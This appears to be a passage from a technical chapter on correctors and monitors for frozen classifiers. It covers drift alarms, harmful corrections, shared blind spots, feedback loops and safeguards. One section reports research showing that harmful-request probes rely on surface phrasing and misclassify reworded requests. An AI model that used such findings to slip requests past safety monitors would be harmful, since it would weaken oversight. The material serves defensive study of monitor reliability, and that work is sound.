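On three datasets where the model predicted a number, such as medical spending or demand for bicycles, WATCH raised an alarm an average of 116 to 190 cases after the right answers suddenly began to follow a different pattern. A test that tracked errors directly took 537 to 803 cases. Both methods had a 1% limit on false alarms. WATCH's advantage was much smaller when both methods only had to keep false alarms infrequent, and it disappeared on the bicycle data. On images, WATCH raised an alarm for severe brightening but not for slight brightening.

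The 1% limit depends on an accurate adjustment for new inputs, so an alarm can also mean that the adjustment has failed. Prinster and colleagues later found that their general theorem needed an extra condition, which their own tests already met. For most operators, getting true labels is a bigger obstacle. A hospital may learn the true label within days, but a company that screens chatbot messages gets true labels only for the messages it pays someone to check.

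## What happens when a correction is wrong?

A wrong correction can turn a right answer into an error, worsen an existing error, remove a real object from the output, or make a doubtful answer look certain. Wrong corrections are most likely when the corrector lacks the information to recognise an error, or when the data have changed since engineers tuned it.

### Four kinds of wrong correction

Suppose a car's camera software labels each object as a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or signpost. A corrector can change a label or delete a detection, and the driving software acts on the result.

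| Wrong correction | Classifier's output | Corrector's output | Change in number of errors | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Right label overwritten | Cyclist, correctly labelled | Pedestrian | +1 | Expects the cyclist to move at walking pace |
| Error made worse | Cyclist labelled "pedestrian" | Signpost | 0 | Expects the cyclist to stay still |
| True detection deleted | Pedestrian, correctly labelled | Nothing | +1 | Drives as if the road were empty |
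| Doubt hidden | Pedestrian labelled "signpost" at 55% | Signpost at 95% | 0 | Doesn't slow down for an uncertain object |

Overwritten labels are the easiest of these to count. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a corrector called GUARD on frozen models that are missing part of their input, such as some leads of a heart recording. GUARD finds similar labelled cases, averages their labels and blends the result with the model's prediction. A small second model scores how likely the blend is to help, and GUARD keeps the original prediction if the score is too low.

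Across seven benchmarks, GUARD made a right decision wrong in 1.3% to 6.4% of cases and a wrong decision right in 3.0% to 23.8%. It fixed between 1.4 and 8 decisions for each one it made wrong. Corrections can also do more harm than good, as when SelfChecker lost accuracy with 100 classes.

A corrector can replace one wrong label with a more harmful one without changing the classifier's accuracy. If it changes a melanoma's label from another type of cancer to a harmless mole, the label is wrong both before and after, but the patient may now go untreated. To find such cases, an operator has to count how often each label replaced another and weight each change by the harm it could do.

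Deleting a true detection is particularly dangerous because the driving software then receives no sign of the object, whereas even a wrong label would show that something is there. In the street video described earlier, a linear corrector removed 9 false detections of pedestrians but also deleted 118 true ones. Losing a person for one frame may not matter, but successive frames look alike, so the corrector may delete the same person repeatedly.

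When a correction hides doubt about a prediction, it affects any later component that relies on the confidence score. In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected a frozen classifier's predictions on ImageNet photographs degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. Replacing every prediction raised accuracy from 44.2% to 58.6%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5.4 to 11.2 percentage points. DOTA, an earlier method in the same tests, was right on only 38% of photographs with glass-like blur and had a gap of 55.5 points on them, which means it was often confident and wrong.

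Pham Cong and colleagues call a correction harmful if it raises the loss by more than 0.05, so their measure includes lost confidence as well as changed labels. With the usual logarithmic loss, this happens when the probability of the true label falls by more than about 5% of its value, for example from 80% to 75%. By this stricter standard, 17% to 32% of the corrections GUARD applied were harmful, depending on the benchmark, although the average loss still fell on all seven benchmarks.

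### Shared blind spots

A monitor that reads the classifier's feature vector can't use information that the vector doesn't contain. Suppose a person in deep shadow and a dark post produce the same vector in a car's classifier. Of the objects that produce it, 60% are posts and the rest are people, but the classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90%. A corrector that learns the true proportions will change the label to "post", which cuts the error rate for these objects from 60% to 40%, the lowest it can achieve. But every person in the group now has the wrong label, so the correction makes the car more dangerous even though it improves accuracy.

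The logarithmic loss separates the part of the error that a corrector can remove from the part that it can't. Let $\pi_k$ be the true share of class $k$ among inputs that look identical to the system, and let $p_k$ be the classifier's probability for that class. The average loss is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k\ln p_k=\underbrace{-\sum_k \pi_k\ln \pi_k}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k\ln\frac{\pi_k}{p_k}}_{\text{correctable error}}.$$

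In the example, 0.67 of the 1.42 total comes from ambiguity and 0.75 comes from the classifier's wrong probabilities. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that a corrector limited to the same information as the classifier can remove only the part due to wrong probabilities.

One experiment used 12 versions of an artificial task. The classifier was about 65% accurate on all of them, but the cause of its errors varied. Correction raised accuracy by 11 points where the errors came mainly from the classifier's bias, but did not raise it where they came mainly from ambiguity. A high error rate is therefore not enough to show that a corrector will help.

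### When the data change

A corrector can start to do net harm even if it catches as many errors as before. The earlier hypothetical monitor caught 60% of the errors made by a classifier that was wrong 8% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2% and a flag precision of 72%. If new cameras made many ordinary images look unusual, the false-alarm rate might rise to 6%. In every 10,000 two-way decisions, the monitor would then flag 480 errors and 552 correct predictions. Flag precision would fall to 47%, and flipping every flagged label would add a net 72 errors.

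The correction method in *Not Every Correction Helps*, called GAIN, addresses this problem by estimating the benefit of each correction separately. It leaves the classifier frozen and keeps a running summary of the feature vectors it has assigned to each class. By comparing a new input with these summaries, it proposes new probabilities $q_k$ to replace the classifier's $s_k$. It then estimates how much the proposal would help and chooses a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The final probabilities are proportional to

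$$s_k^{\,1-\lambda}\,q_k^{\,\lambda}.$$

For example, if the classifier gives two classes 80% and 20%, and the proposal gives them 10% and 90%, a strength of one half produces 40% and 60%.

On a sequence of 15 kinds of image damage, GAIN reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for applying every correction in full. Even applying every correction in full was very useful on average, but its benefit varied over time. When one kind of damage gave way to another, some of the other rules for choosing the correction strength made predictions worse. Summaries built from noisy images, for example, are a poor guide to correcting blurred ones. GAIN's estimates of benefit had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual benefit, so they are informative, but some harmful corrections will still get through.

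Reusing a whole corrector under new conditions can be much worse. Pham Cong and colleagues took GUARD correctors fitted for one set of missing inputs and applied them to another. On three benchmarks, this made accuracy lower than the uncorrected model's in at least one direction of transfer. Harmful corrections reached 52% of cases on a benchmark of muscle signals and 22% and 23% on the other two, all above the researchers' limit of 20%. GUARD's decision rule still prevented some of the damage, since applying the same corrections to every case did harm in 66%, 42% and 43% of cases respectively.

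An update to the classifier can have a similar effect. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. After the model was trained further, the probes still ranked its answers well, but their probabilities were no longer calibrated. A corrector with a fixed threshold of one half could then flip far too many labels or far too few. The paper also proves that no adjustment based only on unlabelled scores can restore calibration after every possible update, so the operator needs fresh labels.

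A probe can also fail because it learned a superficial cue. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden layers of seven language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. They correctly labelled between 0% and 43% of the requests in two new collections of harmful requests, and 79% to 95% in a new collection of harmless ones.

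To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After the researchers reworded the altered requests from two of the collections, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly, so much of the problem came from the phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill a Python process". A corrector based on such a probe could block more harmless messages and release harmful ones that the classifier had caught.

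These results don't show that every probe is fragile. Wang and colleagues trained their probes to recognise harmful requests, not a classifier's mistakes, and simple word counts did almost as well on the original data. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, by contrast, hidden-layer probes caught far more of the classifiers' missed violations than word counts did. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested fixed probes that detect when a language model mixes up details in its prompt. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference, the probes still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models. When two of these changed together, the probes did better on five of the six.

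All of these tests used datasets or artificial changes. Sandoval and Topcu say they haven't tested their system on drift that arises in live use. Changes can also be deliberate. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) warn in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* that the ability to correct an AI system also makes it possible to attack it.

### Correctors that conflict

Correctors are more likely to conflict as operators add more of them for new kinds of error. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) recommends retraining once a system makes too many mistakes.

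Correctors can conflict even if each works well alone. If two correctors recognise the same wrong "benign" label and flip it one after the other, the second flip restores the error. Sandoval and Topcu's design uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" verdicts, so it would apply the wrong probe if another corrector had already changed the verdict.

Engineers can avoid both problems by giving every corrector the classifier's original output and combining their recommendations into one decision. False alarms can still accumulate. If each of 20 correctors wrongly flags 0.2% of correct predictions, together they could flag up to 4%. At that rate, even if the correctors caught every error, flipping all the flagged labels would help only if the classifier was wrong more than 3.8% of the time.

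Retraining can also introduce errors. When Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned a safety classifier and checked it on 1,290 items from outside the drift episode, each training run corrected 3 to 8 verdicts that had been wrong but changed 4 to 8 that had been right.

### When corrected labels become training data

A company that uses its system's final outputs as training labels may teach the next version to repeat the corrector's mistakes. Suppose a corrector wrongly deletes detections of people carrying umbrellas. If engineers use the remaining detections as labels, the next classifier learns to treat these people as background. Its output then matches the corrector's, so comparing the two no longer reveals the error.

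Long tests show that systems that learn from their own predictions can lose almost all their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested such systems on the same 15 kinds of image damage ten times without resetting them. One method, AEA, improved from 54.7% accuracy in the first round to 59.5% in the third, then fell to 8.0% in the fourth and 0.1% in the fifth, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. Another, PAID, declined steadily from 57.8% to 40.2%. A third, REM, stayed near 62% on these images but fell from 60.0% to 0.1% on a second collection.

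AEA, PAID and REM all adjust parameters during use. The three methods that did not, including GAIN, remained stable. This is good evidence for keeping the classifier frozen, although a corrector that learns from its own outputs can still become less accurate. GAIN reduces this risk by giving a corrected label less weight in its summaries if the original classifier gave that label a low probability. Without this weighting, GAIN's first-round accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.9%, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy doubled.

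Labels from people can break the cycle. In *Into the unknown*, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) sent every flagged input to an independent authority, such as a person, for the right label. If the classifier was wrong or the input belonged to a new category, they used the label to retrain a copy of the network. If the classifier was right, they used the label to adjust the monitor. The method depends on someone who can supply the right label, which the researchers note isn't always possible in medical imaging. It also misses errors on inputs the monitor doesn't flag.

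### Safeguards and their limits

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both labels on record | Overwritten labels and feedback from corrected data | Someone must still find out the true label |
| Cap the override rate | A faulty corrector changing many labels | The overrides it allows can still be wrong |
| Switch from replacement to alarms | Falling flag precision after drift | The switch may come too late, and someone must handle the alarms |
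| Roll back the corrector | A faulty corrector or conflicting correctors | The classifier's original errors return |
| Use an independent second check | Blind spots shared by the classifier and corrector | The second check may make the same mistakes |

With both labels on record, an operator can test whether a correction still helps. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) compares the probabilities that the original and corrected predictions gave to each true outcome. As in the betting test in the previous section, a stake grows as evidence builds. If the corrected prediction gave the right answer a probability of 60% and the original gave it 40%, the stake grows by half. Twelve such results in a row would turn \$1 into more than \$100, which would be strong evidence that the correction helps.

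Swapping the two predictions would give a test for when to withdraw the correction. If it worked correctly, this test would rarely withdraw a correction whose probabilities were accurate. Both versions of the test need probabilities as well as labels, and neither can use a case until the true outcome is known.

The simplest cap stops automatic overrides when their rate becomes unusually high. If a corrector normally changes 2% of labels, the system might stop it at 4% and alert an engineer. This limits the damage from a sudden fault in the corrector, but it blocks useful corrections if the classifier suddenly gets worse. The cap also won't detect a corrector that still changes 2% of labels but now chooses the wrong ones.

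GUARD uses a cap on harm instead. Its operator tries different thresholds on $n$ labelled cases and counts the number $h$ in which the system would apply a harmful correction. For a cap of $\alpha$, a threshold is acceptable if

$$\frac{h+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 100 cases and a 20% cap on the share of cases with a harmful correction, up to 19 harmful corrections are acceptable. A 1% cap requires at least 99 cases, and if there are exactly 99, none can have a harmful correction. If future cases come from the same conditions, the expected share with a harmful correction stays within the cap.

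A 20% cap on harmful corrections, measured as a share of all cases, still allows a large share of the corrections themselves to be harmful. On a benchmark for recognising sentiment in video, GUARD applied corrections to about a third of cases. Harmful corrections made up 10.6% of all cases, well below the cap, but 32% of the corrections applied. A corrector that acted on fewer than 20% of cases could meet the cap even if every correction was harmful.

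An overall cap can also leave one group with a high harm rate. In a test with varying combinations of missing inputs, GUARD's harm rate was 17% overall but 29% for the worst combination. Setting a separate threshold for each combination lowered the worst rate to at most 19%.

Minimising harm alone can remove most of a corrector's benefit. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) studied medical models that revise their predictions after someone corrects an intermediate finding, such as the shape of a lesion. The models selected for low harm did less harm on new cases, but they also fixed fewer wrong predictions and had a higher overall loss in all six training runs. An operator should therefore track how many errors a corrector fixes as well as how many it causes.

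Switching to alarms makes sense because a monitor can be too imprecise for automatic flips but still useful to a reviewer. In the drift example, 47% of the flags were right, so a reviewer would find an error in almost half the flagged cases. The operator can estimate this percentage by labelling a random sample of recent flags. With a sample of 50, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the original 72% from 50%. If the alarms become too frequent, alarm fatigue may cancel the benefit.

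Rolling back the corrector is easy if the classifier has stayed frozen, but it doesn't undo a braking decision or a medical treatment. The operator also has to find any corrected labels that have entered a training set, which requires a record of where each label came from. If the vendor has updated the classifier, restoring only an old corrector could pair it with feature vectors it was never fitted to, so the operator should store and restore compatible versions of the classifier and corrector.

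An independent check is most useful before an override that the system can't easily reverse. Suppose the corrector in the street video could delete a pedestrian only if a second detector also found nobody there. If that detector recognised 90% of real pedestrians, and its mistakes were unrelated to the corrector's, it would reduce the wrong deletions from 118 to about 12.

Real checks are rarely that independent. Khokhar and colleagues' two image networks, for example, made many of the same mistakes with high confidence. A check that uses a different sensor, such as radar, is more promising because it can supply information missing from the camera image. Engineers still need to measure how often both systems fail on the same case.
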